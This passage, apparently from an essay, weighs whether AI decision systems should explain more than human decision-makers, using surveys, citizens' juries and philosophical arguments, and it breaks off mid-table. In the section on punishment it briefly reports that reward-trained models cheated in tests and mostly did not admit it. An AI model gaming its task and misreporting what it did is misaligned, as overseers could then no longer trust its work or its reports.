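None of these safeguards reveals how anyone reached a decision. Cross-examination tests the evidence and an appeal can correct a wrong result, but neither shows how the jurors reasoned. A bank could provide similar safeguards for an opaque model by letting applicants correct their files, testing the model before using it and having someone else reconsider refusals. By this standard, the recruiter has the weakest case for not explaining his decisions, because he needs no licence, hears no cross-examination and seldom faces an appeal.

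### How much more people ask of an algorithm

These rules were made by legislators and courts, and the public may see things differently. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues measured this in *The Human Black-Box* (2022). In three experiments with about 200 people each, participants read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm. They then rated how far the decision-maker should have to explain exactly which information it had used and how it had weighted it. On this scale, 1 is the weakest demand and 7 the strongest:

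| Decision | Demand on the person | Demand on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assesses whether a car thief will reoffend | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Recruiter assesses recorded video interviews | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Radiologist makes a diagnosis from scans | 5.43 | 5.77 |

Participants demanded more of the algorithm every time, so the double standard exists in public attitudes as well as in some laws. But the difference was always less than one point, and participants also demanded a lot from people. Most legal systems do not require a judge to state exactly how she weighted each piece of information, yet participants leaned clearly towards requiring it. The widespread acceptance of unexplained human decisions may owe more to institutions than to public opinion, although survey participants can ask for more explanation without giving anything up.

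The gap was widest for the recruiter, from whom participants demanded the least explanation. The recruiter also has the fewest other safeguards, so people seem to relax their demands even where fewer other safeguards protect them.

### Why a judge seems easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask less of human decision-makers partly because they wrongly believe they already understand them. In their main experiments, participants rated how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm would assess a defendant, examine an MRI scan or evaluate a video interview, and they claimed to understand the person better. Other participants had to explain the process before rating their understanding, which usually makes people more realistic about what they know. Their ratings were lower than the first group's for both, especially for the person, and in some scenarios the difference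 between the person and the algorithm disappeared.

In a follow-up experiment on diagnosing arthritis, participants at first rated their understanding of the radiologist at 4.17 out of 7 and of the algorithm at 3.23. They then tried to describe the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck, and rated their understanding again. The rating for the radiologist fell by 1.06 points and the rating for the algorithm by 0.51.

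The proposed cause is projection. People imagine how they would make the decision, then assume a judge or radiologist makes it in much the same way. They are less likely to assume this of an algorithm.

To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether an offender will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. Neither statement describes how judges work, but the first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 in the second. The two groups rated their understanding of an algorithm almost the same, at 3.96 and 3.99.

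In the arthritis experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. This lowered the rating of how well they understood the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25 but did not lower the rating for the algorithm. These participants did not claim to understand the radiologist better than the algorithm.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, also found that people think they understand how doctors decide better than they do. Their experiments, with 2,699 participants, link this overconfidence to people's reluctance to use medical AI. Two research teams have now found that people overestimate their understanding, so the effect is probably real.

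The experiments support the equal-opacity argument less than they seem to. They show that the public overestimates its understanding of experts, but experts may still understand themselves well or badly. If a layperson can't describe how a radiologist reads a scan, that only shows a gap in the layperson's knowledge. The radiologist might describe it quite well, especially if her training included explicit rules, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested of other professionals.

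The illusion also accounts for only part of people's distrust of algorithms. In another experiment, 300 participants imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them after a video interview. Their trust in the decision averaged 4.05 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues estimate that 0.44 points of this gap, or a little over a third, came from participants feeling that they understood the recruiter better than the algorithm. Even participants who had just listed ways they differed from the recruiter trusted him more than other participants trusted the algorithm.

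Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who believe they could look up an explanation of an algorithm feel they understand it, even if they never read the explanation. This can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A legal right to an explanation might have the same effect on applicants who never use it. People may also feel they understand a loan officer because they could ask him to explain, but these experiments did not test that.

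### When an explanation costs accuracy

Most people will say they want an explanation when getting one involves no trade-off, so researchers learn more by asking what people would give up for one. The most thorough attempt to do this used citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence on a policy question, discuss it and vote.

In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two such juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who roughly matched the English population and met for five days. They considered four uses of AI and chose between three systems for each. The first was less accurate than human experts but could explain its decisions fully. The second was as accurate as the experts and could name the important factors but not how they mattered. The third was more accurate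 than the experts and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons were mostly about what an explanation could achieve. A rejected candidate can use one to do better next time, and an offender can learn what to work on, but a patient with a new kidney mainly needs the kidney to work. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine. Many thought there was no single best person for a job, so a small gain in accuracy mattered less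 to them in recruitment.

In one argument, unlike the others, jurors appealed to custom. They thought that stroke patients had little need for an explanation because doctors do not normally explain how they made the diagnosis. If doctors routinely explained their diagnoses, the same jurors might have expected a machine to explain its own.

The difference between medicine and the other fields is large, but the choice of witnesses may have contributed to it. For the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to the patients' side, including someone waiting for a kidney. For the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from rejected candidates or offenders. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, while Manchester's jurors split evenly among all three.

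Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,475 people in seven studies. When participants rated the importance of explanations for 20 uses of AI, parole decisions were at the top of the scale and sorting photographs was near the bottom. Whether the AI decided alone or only advised a human made no clear difference to the ratings. The public therefore doesn't seem to share the GDPR's special concern with "solely" automated decisions.

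To find out what affects these ratings, the researchers compared versions of the same scenario, such as a system that allocates vaccines. People considered explanations more important when the stakes were higher and when there was not enough for everyone. The ratings hardly depended on the system's accuracy.

When participants had to choose between accuracy and explanations, however, they leaned towards accuracy. They chose on a slider that ran from a completely accurate system with no explanations to a fully explainable one with no accuracy. They leaned further towards accuracy when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important. These findings can both hold, because people with more to lose from a decision have more reason to want it both explained and correct.

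People leaned only slightly toward accuracy. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have been near the middle or on the other side. The effect of stakes was extremely small when each participant saw only one version of a scenario. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

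### Studies that favour explanation

Other surveys, most of them newer, seem to point the other way. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 596 people in Singapore to choose between hypothetical hospital systems that differed in six features, and calculated from the choices how much each feature mattered. Who bears responsibility for the advice counted for 31.5 per cent, explainability for 27.7 per cent, and the quality of the advice for only about 9 per cent.

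But even the worst system in the Singapore study was as good as a doctor, so respondents could insist on an explanation without accepting worse care than a human would give. In the British juries, the system that gave a full explanation made more mistakes than experts, and at the far end of Nussberger's slider, the system had no accuracy at all. These results are consistent if people will give up some extra accuracy for an explanation but will not accept dangerous medicine for it.

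The results of a larger survey are harder to reconcile with those of the British juries. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 13,800 patients in 43 countries. According to Toh and colleagues, about 70 per cent of them preferred explainable AI even if it was less accurate. The citizens' jurors chose the opposite by a wide margin after five days of evidence and discussion. Patients might change their minds after a similar process, or people outside Britain might still prefer explainable AI. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

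The Singaporeans most liked advice that "can be explained like a doctor's". This preference holds the machine to the same standard as a person, so it isn't a double standard. However, Cadario and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions, so they may overrate that standard.

People may also want the machine to think like a doctor. In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for AI modelled on human reasoning, participants' second choice was a system that reasoned like a thoughtful person but could not be adjusted. They ranked it above an equally understandable system that could be adjusted but reasoned like a machine. Since being able to correct a system is useful, this ranking suggests that people value familiar reasoning for its own sake.

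### What is known about differences between countries

If expectations about explanation are partly cultural, they should vary between cultures. Uwe Peters and Mary Carman (2024) examine this possibility in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, starting from psychological studies of how people explain each other's behaviour. In individualist countries such as the United States, participants tended to cite internal causes, like a person's beliefs or character. In more collectivist countries, including India, South Korea and China, they more often cited the situation. For example, an American might explain a bank robbery by the robber's greed, while an Indian might point to his poverty.

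Most explanation tools describe what happened inside the model. Peters and Carman suspect that explanations referring to rules, roles or circumstances would help many people more. For example, a tool might tell the loan applicant that the model gave a large negative weight to her missed payments, while an explanation based on rules would tell her that the bank requires three years without missed payments for a loan of this size.

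A review examined 206 studies, published up to July 2022, in which people had judged explanations from AI systems. Only 107 reported where the participants came from. In 87 of the 107, all participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and in nine they all came from elsewhere. Yet in 75 of the 107, the researchers drew conclusions about users or people in general. In 193 of the 206, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect the results.

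This is strong evidence that researchers have neglected most of the world's population, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere want different explanations from AI. Peters and Carman say they know of no study that has tested this. Several of the psychological studies they rely on date from the 1980s and 1990s and concern human behaviour, not loan refusals. People within a country also differ a great deal. Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns the kind of explanation people prefer, and someone who prefers to hear about rules may demand just as much from a person as from a machine.

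The best direct comparison is between Denmark and Singapore, where Toh and colleagues adapted the questionnaire from the Danish survey *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021). Danes and Singaporeans both ranked responsibility first among the main considerations, followed by explainability and then tests for discrimination. Singaporeans did attach more value to a doctor-like explanation than to having a doctor take responsibility. But the Singaporean respondents belonged to a panel that regularly answers questions about health and ethics, and more than half had a university degree, so this difference may be due to who was surveyed rather than to nationality.

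Toh and colleagues also contrast Singapore with the United States, where Nussberger and colleagues found that people put accuracy first. That comparison is much weaker because the two teams offered people different choices. In the 2026 study *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, heart patients in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain gave broadly similar answers, and all three groups had high expectations of transparency. However, these countries are neighbours with much in common, and the study did not measure culture directly.

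None of these surveys asked people to compare a human decision with a machine's, so none of them can show that the double standard varies between countries. It might vary, since people often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, and *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that this pattern does not hold everywhere. But cooperating in a game is very different from demanding reasons for a refused loan, so the finding may not apply to explanations.

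### Custom, risk and error

The best evidence that culture shapes demands for explanation therefore concerns human decision-makers. European countries impose different rules on juries that make the same decision with the same consequences, and their governments defend those rules as part of their history. Nobody has shown that culture has a comparable influence on the explanations demanded of machines. The evidence doesn't support claims that Europeans regulate AI more strictly because of their culture, or that Asians would accept less explanation.

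Within one country, custom can still affect what people ask of machines, as it did when the British jurors cited normal practice in stroke care. But custom is a poor guide to policy, because it may have arisen for reasons that do not apply to a machine. Doctors may skip the explanation because a stroke patient needs treatment within hours, but a program could print one without delaying treatment.

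Much of the variation, however, is a reasoned response to the decision at hand. The same 36 jurors wanted more explanation in criminal justice than in kidney transplants, and the same participants in Nussberger's experiments wanted more when the stakes were higher. The jurors' own reasons explain the difference well enough. They asked whether the person affected could use an explanation, how likely the data were to be biased, and how much harm a mistake would do. National culture cannot explain why one person gives different answers about different decisions.

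The illusion of understanding is a mistake, not a custom or a response to risk, and people partly correct it when they have to describe how a judge or radiologist works. To the extent that the double standard rests on this mistake, the remedy is to ask judges more questions.

Bonezzi and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the judge, the recruiter or the algorithm was. Someone who knows that judges are trained and can be overruled, but knows nothing about the algorithm, may reasonably want more explanation of the algorithm's decision. It is uncertain how much of the gap between what people ask of humans and of algorithms comes from such differences in knowledge. An experiment could test this by telling participants that the human and the algorithm have the same record of accuracy and that their decisions carry the same right of appeal, then measuring how much of the gap remains.

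## Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

The fact that people ask more of algorithms than of human experts doesn't show that they should. Premise 4 of the equal-opacity argument is that similar decisions should meet similar standards. Few philosophers reject this outright. Most who want stricter rules for machines argue instead that a model's refusal of a loan is not similar to a loan officer's. They disagree about which difference matters, and not all the differences they cite are reasons to require more explanation.

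### The case for one standard

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. They object to demands for a particular kind of explanation, one that exposes a system's internal workings, because nobody asks this of a judge. To show what people ask for instead, they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances" from which to explain what something does:

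- The *physical stance* explains behaviour by what a thing is made of and the laws of physics and chemistry.
- The *design stance* explains it by how the parts work together. Small children can operate a video recorder this way, because they know what each button is for.
- The *intentional stance* explains it by beliefs and desires, as if the thing were choosing rationally.

Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. That is an explanation from the intentional stance, and it would satisfy a friend who asked. A description of billions of neurons would be longer and more complete, but the friend would learn less from it.

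Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions work the same way. People ask a judge or a lender for reasons so they can check whether a decision was justified, and the main considerations are enough for that. Human decision-makers have never had to explain themselves from the design stance, so machines making the same decisions should not have to either. For a machine, the equivalent of Mary's reasons would be a statement of how much each factor counted, or of which change would have altered the result.

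They add that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. Parole and medical screening decisions would require regular independent performance checks, whether people or programs made the decisions. A program that recommends films might need only a certificate issued before its first use.

As an exception, they thought regulators would probably be justified in holding machines to a higher standard if machines could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They saw no similar case for demanding better explanations, because as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

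This is a good argument against the House of Lords committee's demand for "a full and satisfactory explanation", but it is too optimistic about the tools. Zerilli and colleagues expected programs that approximate a model to give reasons like Mary's. Later tests found that SHAP was often little better than guessing when used to predict the effect of changing an input. A list of factors has the same form as a judge's reasons but may still mislead an applicant who relies on it.

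The exception also applies more widely than they thought. A bank can rerun a credit model on altered files, which it can't do with a loan officer, so such models do have the greater potential for transparency. The reasoning behind the exception would therefore justify holding them to a stricter standard.

### Who designed the decision-maker

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard with the example of the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board a Boeing 737 MAX 8. A faulty sensor had signalled that the plane's nose was too high, and a flight-control program pushed the nose down in response. From the intentional stance, the program "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That account leaves out the fact engineers most needed to know, that the program relied on a single sensor, so one broken part could bring down the aircraft.

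Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that some decisions require an explanation from the design stance. They accept that this can also be true of people. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than any wish to insult people. But neuroscientists can seldom explain a person's decision from the wiring of the brain, while engineers can often explain how an algorithm works. If important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, machine decisions will need fuller explanations than human ones. People also choose how an algorithm works and can change it, which makes them more responsible for its decisions than for those of another person.

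The Boeing program was ordinary software with written rules, so the example doesn't show that anyone could give such an explanation for a neural network. The people who needed the explanation were also investigators and engineers, not passengers, who needed a safe plane.

Organisations also design the work of their human decision-makers. A bank writes the lending policy, sets the bonuses and decides how many files an officer must process each day. If its officers refuse too many people because they have four minutes per file, the most useful explanation is the bank's procedures, not any officer's beliefs. The argument from design therefore also applies to human institutions, though not to human brains.

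The case for a stricter standard is strongest when a bank chooses a model. The bank can't hire a loan officer whose brain auditors can read, but it can often use a readable scorecard that predicts about as well as a neural network. If it chooses the neural network anyway, it is responsible for the model's opacity and can't use that opacity as an excuse. A duty to explain only as much as is feasible, like the one in South Korea's law, would reward the bank for choosing the more complicated model.

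### Models with no recognisable reasons

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some models have nothing to report from the intentional stance. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each of which gives the colour of one pixel. The network combines these inputs into more abstract features, one of which might be:

x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³

Even if this feature decides whether the network reports a dog, nobody can translate it into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". The network may have reported a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture the colour of that pixel may make no difference. Dennett allows talk of a system's beliefs only where it helps people predict what the system will do, and here it doesn't. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box. They think people can explain it only from the design stance until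 researchers find a faithful way to interpret it.

People can't say much about how they recognise a dog either. Zerilli and colleagues are also concerned with decisions about people, which often rest on inputs that everyone understands, such as age or income. Some very large models also do better on Dennett's test than this example suggests, since the reasons language models give help observers, on average, predict their later answers.

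Where the argument does apply, it isn't clear what a design explanation would achieve. An engineer could describe the network's layers, its training pictures and the procedure that adjusted its weights. This might help her find a general fault, such as training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, but it wouldn't explain why the network detected no dog in this picture. If nobody can state a system's reasons and its mistakes would be serious, its owner should test it more thoroughly or not use it. Demanding an explanation that nobody can give has the same effect as banning the system, and it would be more honest to ban it openly.

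### Familiar faults and new ones

Hill grants for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but objects that their opacity is more dangerous. Some people who worry about advanced AI think an opaque machine might carry out its instructions by doing something as strange as turning the universe into paper clips. An official's hidden thoughts won't lead her to do that. If the machine could also give plausible reasons for its actions, as people can, those reasons would only make the danger harder to notice.

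Hill similarly argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but machines may be racist in new ways and hide it by new means. He denies that treating machines differently for this reason is a double standard. If new kinds of humans appeared who varied as much as AI systems and changed as fast, he would not entrust decisions to them either. If there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed slowly and people had observed it for a long time, he thinks there might be no relevant difference between it and humans.

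His description of humans is too kind. Prejudice harms people even when it is familiar, and it varies more than he suggests. The magistrates in Harris County differed so much that a decision tree built for one usually predicted another's decisions badly. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a large American experiment in which employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back black applicants than white ones, a gap that varied greatly between employers.

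Machines make mistakes no person would. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) describes a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE". The ambulance scanner stamped that word on its images, and patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance.

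Machines are less varied than Hill supposes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

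The experiment by Bone and colleagues tests his claim that machines change fast. They gave ten language models a job advertisement and two applicants, and asked which one to interview. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want.

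Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. It also lowered the callback rate of applicants over 45 by about 3.6 percentage points relative to those under 35, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models. An employer who installs a new version of a model could therefore introduce a bias that the old one lacked. This supports Hill's point about speed, though discrimination against older workers is not a new form of prejudice. The ten models were also fairly small, because each had to run on a single processor.

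Zerilli and colleagues would reply that people are biased too, and that bias is easier to remove from a machine. Developers can retrain a model on better data, whereas evidence often fails to change a person's lifelong prejudice. But the hiring experiment shows that removing bias from a model can be harder than this implies. In one family of models, Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to the same stage of post-training that most improved the model's judgement of skills, so simply removing that stage would also lose the improvement.

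The researchers found the bias by running every version of every model 121,600 times, without asking any model to explain itself. Hill wants decision-makers to be stable, uniform and safe, which people can judge mainly by observing many decisions. His argument therefore supports testing a model before use and again after every update. It supports explanation mainly where a failure would be catastrophic but so rare that tests might miss it. Experts would then have good reason to trace the calculation as far as they can. A credit scorecard that has not changed for ten years is probably more stable than the bank's staff, so the argument gives no reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

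### One model, a million applicants

Many people think machines should meet a stricter standard because their errors can affect more people. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the people whose files reach him, while a faulty model can treat every applicant to the bank in the same wrong way. Zerilli and colleagues disagree, because some people's decisions also reach very far. A head of government can send an army to war, and a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. In their view, wider reach means higher stakes, which should raise the standard for humans and machines alike.

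They are right that scale is not unique to machines, since a lending manual that 5,000 officers must follow has it too. But in giving this answer, they concede most of the opposing argument. If reach raises the stakes, a model that replaces 1,000 loan officers should meet a higher standard than each of those officers did, even though every refusal still concerns one loan. A credit model also usually works in private, while a supreme court has to defend its rulings in public.

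Creel and Hellman call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that one such employer is foolish but wrongs nobody, because applicants have no general right to a hiring rule that serves the employer's aims well. If most employers use the same software, however, someone it misjudges may be shut out of most jobs. They note that over a third of the Fortune 100, a list of America's largest companies, used the same company's screening program. They argue that excluding people on that scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none.

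In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 employers each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. This contrast exaggerates the effect of the models, because human recruiters don't rank people at random, and those who read the same CVs would also turn down many of the same applicants, often for good reasons.

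Bone and colleagues found that the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it. After post-training, the share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across combinations of race, gender and age, mainly because of the age bias. Some of the overall rise probably came from greater accuracy, since models that correctly identify the relevant skills will agree more often about who lacks them. Without human recruiters' judgements of the same applicants for comparison, it is hard to say how much worse the models made things.

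Creel and Hellman recommend spreading the errors across different applicants. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One program finds all of them except Alice, and another finds all of them except Juan. The programs are equally accurate, but if every employer uses the first, Alice never gets an interview. If employers choose between the two at random for each application, both she and Juan will have a chance somewhere. This works even if nobody knows why either program makes its mistake.

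Scale is therefore mostly a reason to test models across a whole market and to prevent one model, or several similar ones, from dominating it. Scale also reduces the work needed to explain each decision. A bank that spends six months studying how its model treats missed payments can use the results for every applicant, while a study of one loan officer helps only the people he sees.

### Decision-makers that cannot be punished

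Officials who make serious mistakes risk dismissal, disgrace or prison. Some people conclude that machines need closer scrutiny because they can't be punished. Zerilli and colleagues reply that threats are necessary only because people can have bad motives. On this view, a machine that can't be tempted doesn't need to be deterred, because it already meets the standard that punishment helps people reach.

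That reply was more convincing in 2019, when they wrote it. Developers now train many language models by rewarding success, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing the task properly. In the British tests described earlier, five leading models cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Training can push such models towards bad conduct, much as a badly designed bonus can push a salesman, whether or not the models have motives.

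Even a simple credit model has an owner with motives. A bank may profit from a model that quietly turns away customers who are expensive to serve, and can then blame the computer. Besides deterring people, punishment gives the injured person someone who has to answer for what happened, and it often comes with compensation.

The law can achieve much of this by making the bank liable for wrongful refusals, as employers often are for their staff's mistakes. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works if the bank has to pay whatever the cause of the error, but she does if she must first prove that someone was at fault. Buijsman points out that a person who relied on an opaque system can blame the system, and then nobody may be able to say why it went wrong. Lawmakers could respond by requiring better explanations or by making the bank prove that it was not at fault.

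A court could also hold the bank to the reasons it gives for its model's decisions, which would provide part of the commitment that Peters finds missing in machines.

Another argument for being more lenient with people is that they often decide in groups, whose members must justify themselves to one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the request included the words "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. They add that, by the same argument, a group would be more transparent than one person deciding alone. The argument therefore supports favouring groups over individuals, but gives no reason to favour humans in general over machines.

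### What privacy protects

Another difference, which Günther and Kasirzadeh mention only in a footnote, is that people have a right to privacy that protects them from some forms of inspection. To find out exactly why a loan officer refused an applicant, an investigator might want to read the officer's private messages or scan his brain, and a decent legal system would not allow it. Running a model on altered files involves no such intrusion.

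This is a good reason to inspect machines more deeply than people, even when the information would be equally useful in both cases. But it has limits, because a model may have memorised records about other people, and publishing its weights could invade their privacy. That risk is a reason to restrict who examines the model, as the CJEU did when it let courts and data protection authorities see material that the applicant might not.

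Privacy also protects a loan officer's inner life much more than his conduct at work. His employer can compare how he treats similar applicants, as researchers did with the magistrates in Harris County, or mix test files in with the real ones, without asking about his private thoughts. An institution that never checks its staff's decisions can't use their privacy as an excuse.

### Giving a case proper consideration

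Most of these arguments are about avoiding bad results. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, ask instead what a decision-maker owes the person affected. Their answer is consideration, which includes duties about what to believe and how to act. They argue that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and that this counts heavily against opaque systems.

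Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) call the two kinds of consideration evidential and moral in *What We Owe to Decision Subjects*, an earlier talk on the same argument. Proper consideration sometimes requires transparency, but the amount and kind depend on the decision. They think starting with transparency can distract people from what matters more.

Suppose the loan applicant encloses payslips showing that her employer paid her late three times. A bank that considers her case properly would take this evidence into account. If its model never receives the payslips, the bank has ignored them, and anyone who looks at the list of inputs can see this. If the model receives them but nobody knows what difference they make, the bank can't tell whether it has considered her case properly.

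A loan officer who skims an applicant's file fails her in the same way, and a jury that ignores a defence witness fails the defendant, so the duty applies to people as well. The duty is unusual because the bank needs the explanation before the applicant does. To consider her application properly, the bank has to know how its model treats payslips, whether or not she ever asks. A law that requires an explanation only on request would not ensure that the bank knows this.

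Creel and Hellman would probably set a lower standard for private employers and lenders. They imagine an employer who hires whomever he wants, by a rule that neither he nor the applicants can work out, and say it is not clear that he wrongs anybody. In their view, explanations help expose forbidden factors such as race, correct false data and show people what they could improve, but none of this requires the whole rule to be understandable. They make an exception for criminal justice, where the stakes for the accused are so high that courts have a duty to be accurate.

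Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, bases the demand for transparency on people's control over their own lives. An opaque system can hide how a person could influence its decisions. If the applicant knows that she would get the loan with debts of $4,000 instead of $12,000, she can decide whether it is worth paying off the $8,000. This is an argument for giving her an explanation, and a counterfactual explanation would be enough. But she has just as little control when a loan officer refuses to give his reasons, so the argument does not require a stricter standard for machines.

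In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg reject any such right, arguing that it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right.

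It is hard to know how rare errors in people's files are, because people who never get an explanation seldom discover them. In the Austrian phone contract case, the court noticed a conflict between the customer's good rating and her rejection only because the company had given her some information. American credit law avoids the complaint about singling out machines simply by requiring lenders to give reasons whether a person or a model made the decision.

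### When a person has to check the machine

Many AI systems only advise a person, who then makes the decision. Buijsman uses this fact to argue against philosophers who think an accurate system needs no explanation. Accurate advice doesn't help unless the person knows when to follow it.

In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a program that was right 86 per cent of the time. When the program disagreed with them, they usually kept their own answer. By contrast, in a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a program that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they relied on the better program and made less effort themselves.

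Better explanations might help people decide when to trust the advice, but the evidence is thin. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals made little or no difference. He blames the quality of the explanations, and cites a few experiments in which explanations designed for the task reduced blind reliance. The same reasoning would apply to a human adviser, since a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion also needs to know why the colleague disagrees.

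His own solution is to use opaque systems where nobody has to explain their output. At one health insurer, a program pays claims that it scores highly and passes the rest to an employee, who decides without its help. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore get reasons from the person who refused it. A bank could handle loans the same way.

This satisfies a demand for human reasons, but it doesn't make those reasons reliable. The employee may not know what influenced her. She also knows that the program didn't approve the claim, which could make her more likely to refuse it even if she never sees the score. The insurer would have to test for this, for example by mixing in some claims that the program would have approved.

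### What each reason supports

The reasons for asking more of machines support quite different measures, and most of them apply to some human institutions as well.

| Reason | What it mainly supports | Does it apply to human institutions? |
|---|---|---|
| People design and choose machines | Design explanations for investigators; simpler models where they work as well | Yes, to their policies and incentives |
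| Some models have no recognisable reasons | More testing, or not using the model | Partly, to judgements based on intuition |
| Machines have unfamiliar faults and change fast | Testing before use and after every update | Yes, to new and untried procedures |
| One model decides many cases | Testing across the market; a variety of models | Yes, to any rule that many officials follow |
| Nobody can punish a machine | Liability for its owner | Yes, and many employers already have it |
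| People have a right to privacy | Deeper inspection of machines | Only to conduct at work |
| Decision-makers owe people consideration | Explanation for the decision-maker | Yes |
| People need some control over their lives | Explanation for the person affected | Yes |
| Someone has to check the advice | Explanation for the person who checks | Yes, to human advisers |

None of these arguments refutes Premise 4. Even Hill, who wants a higher standard for machines, would apply it to humans who were equally strange. But the premise supports the equal-opacity argument less than it seems to, because a model and a loan officer can make the same decision about the same file and still differ in how many people their mistakes affect, how well their faults are known and how easy each is to examine. A single standard that accounts for these differences will often require more testing of the model than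 of the loan officer.

The standard for machines will sometimes require more explanation than the standard for people. The best reasons for this are that a bank chooses its model and can rerun it easily without invading anyone's privacy. These reasons are strongest for ordinary credit models, which are fairly easy to explain. They also count against replacing such a model with an opaque one that predicts no better. They don't show that anyone should demand a complete explanation of a large neural network.

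Who or what made the decision matters much less to the refused applicant. She needs to know what counted against her and what she could change, whether a model or a loan officer turned her down. If a model decided, the bank may be able to tell her that smaller debts would have been enough, and it should do so even if it couldn't say the same about an officer's decision. If an officer decided, the bank should at least give her his reasons and check that he tends to follow them, by comparing his decisions or sending him test files.

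## How rules can handle systems that cannot be fully explained

Some organisations will still want models that nobody can fully explain, because opaque models are usually the most accurate for images, speech and free text. A regulator can forbid such models for certain decisions, require explanation only as far as it is feasible, or accept proof that the system performs well. It can also give the people affected some other way to challenge the result. The right choice depends partly on how much requiring an explanation reduces accuracy and how many mistakes the explanation helps people correct.

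### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose an organisation must decide 10,000 cases and can use an opaque model that gets 5 per cent wrong, an interpretable model that gets 7 per cent wrong, or a person who gets 10 per cent wrong.

| Decision-maker | Errors | Corrections needed to match the opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 500 | None |
| Interpretable model | 700 | 200 (29 per cent of its errors) |
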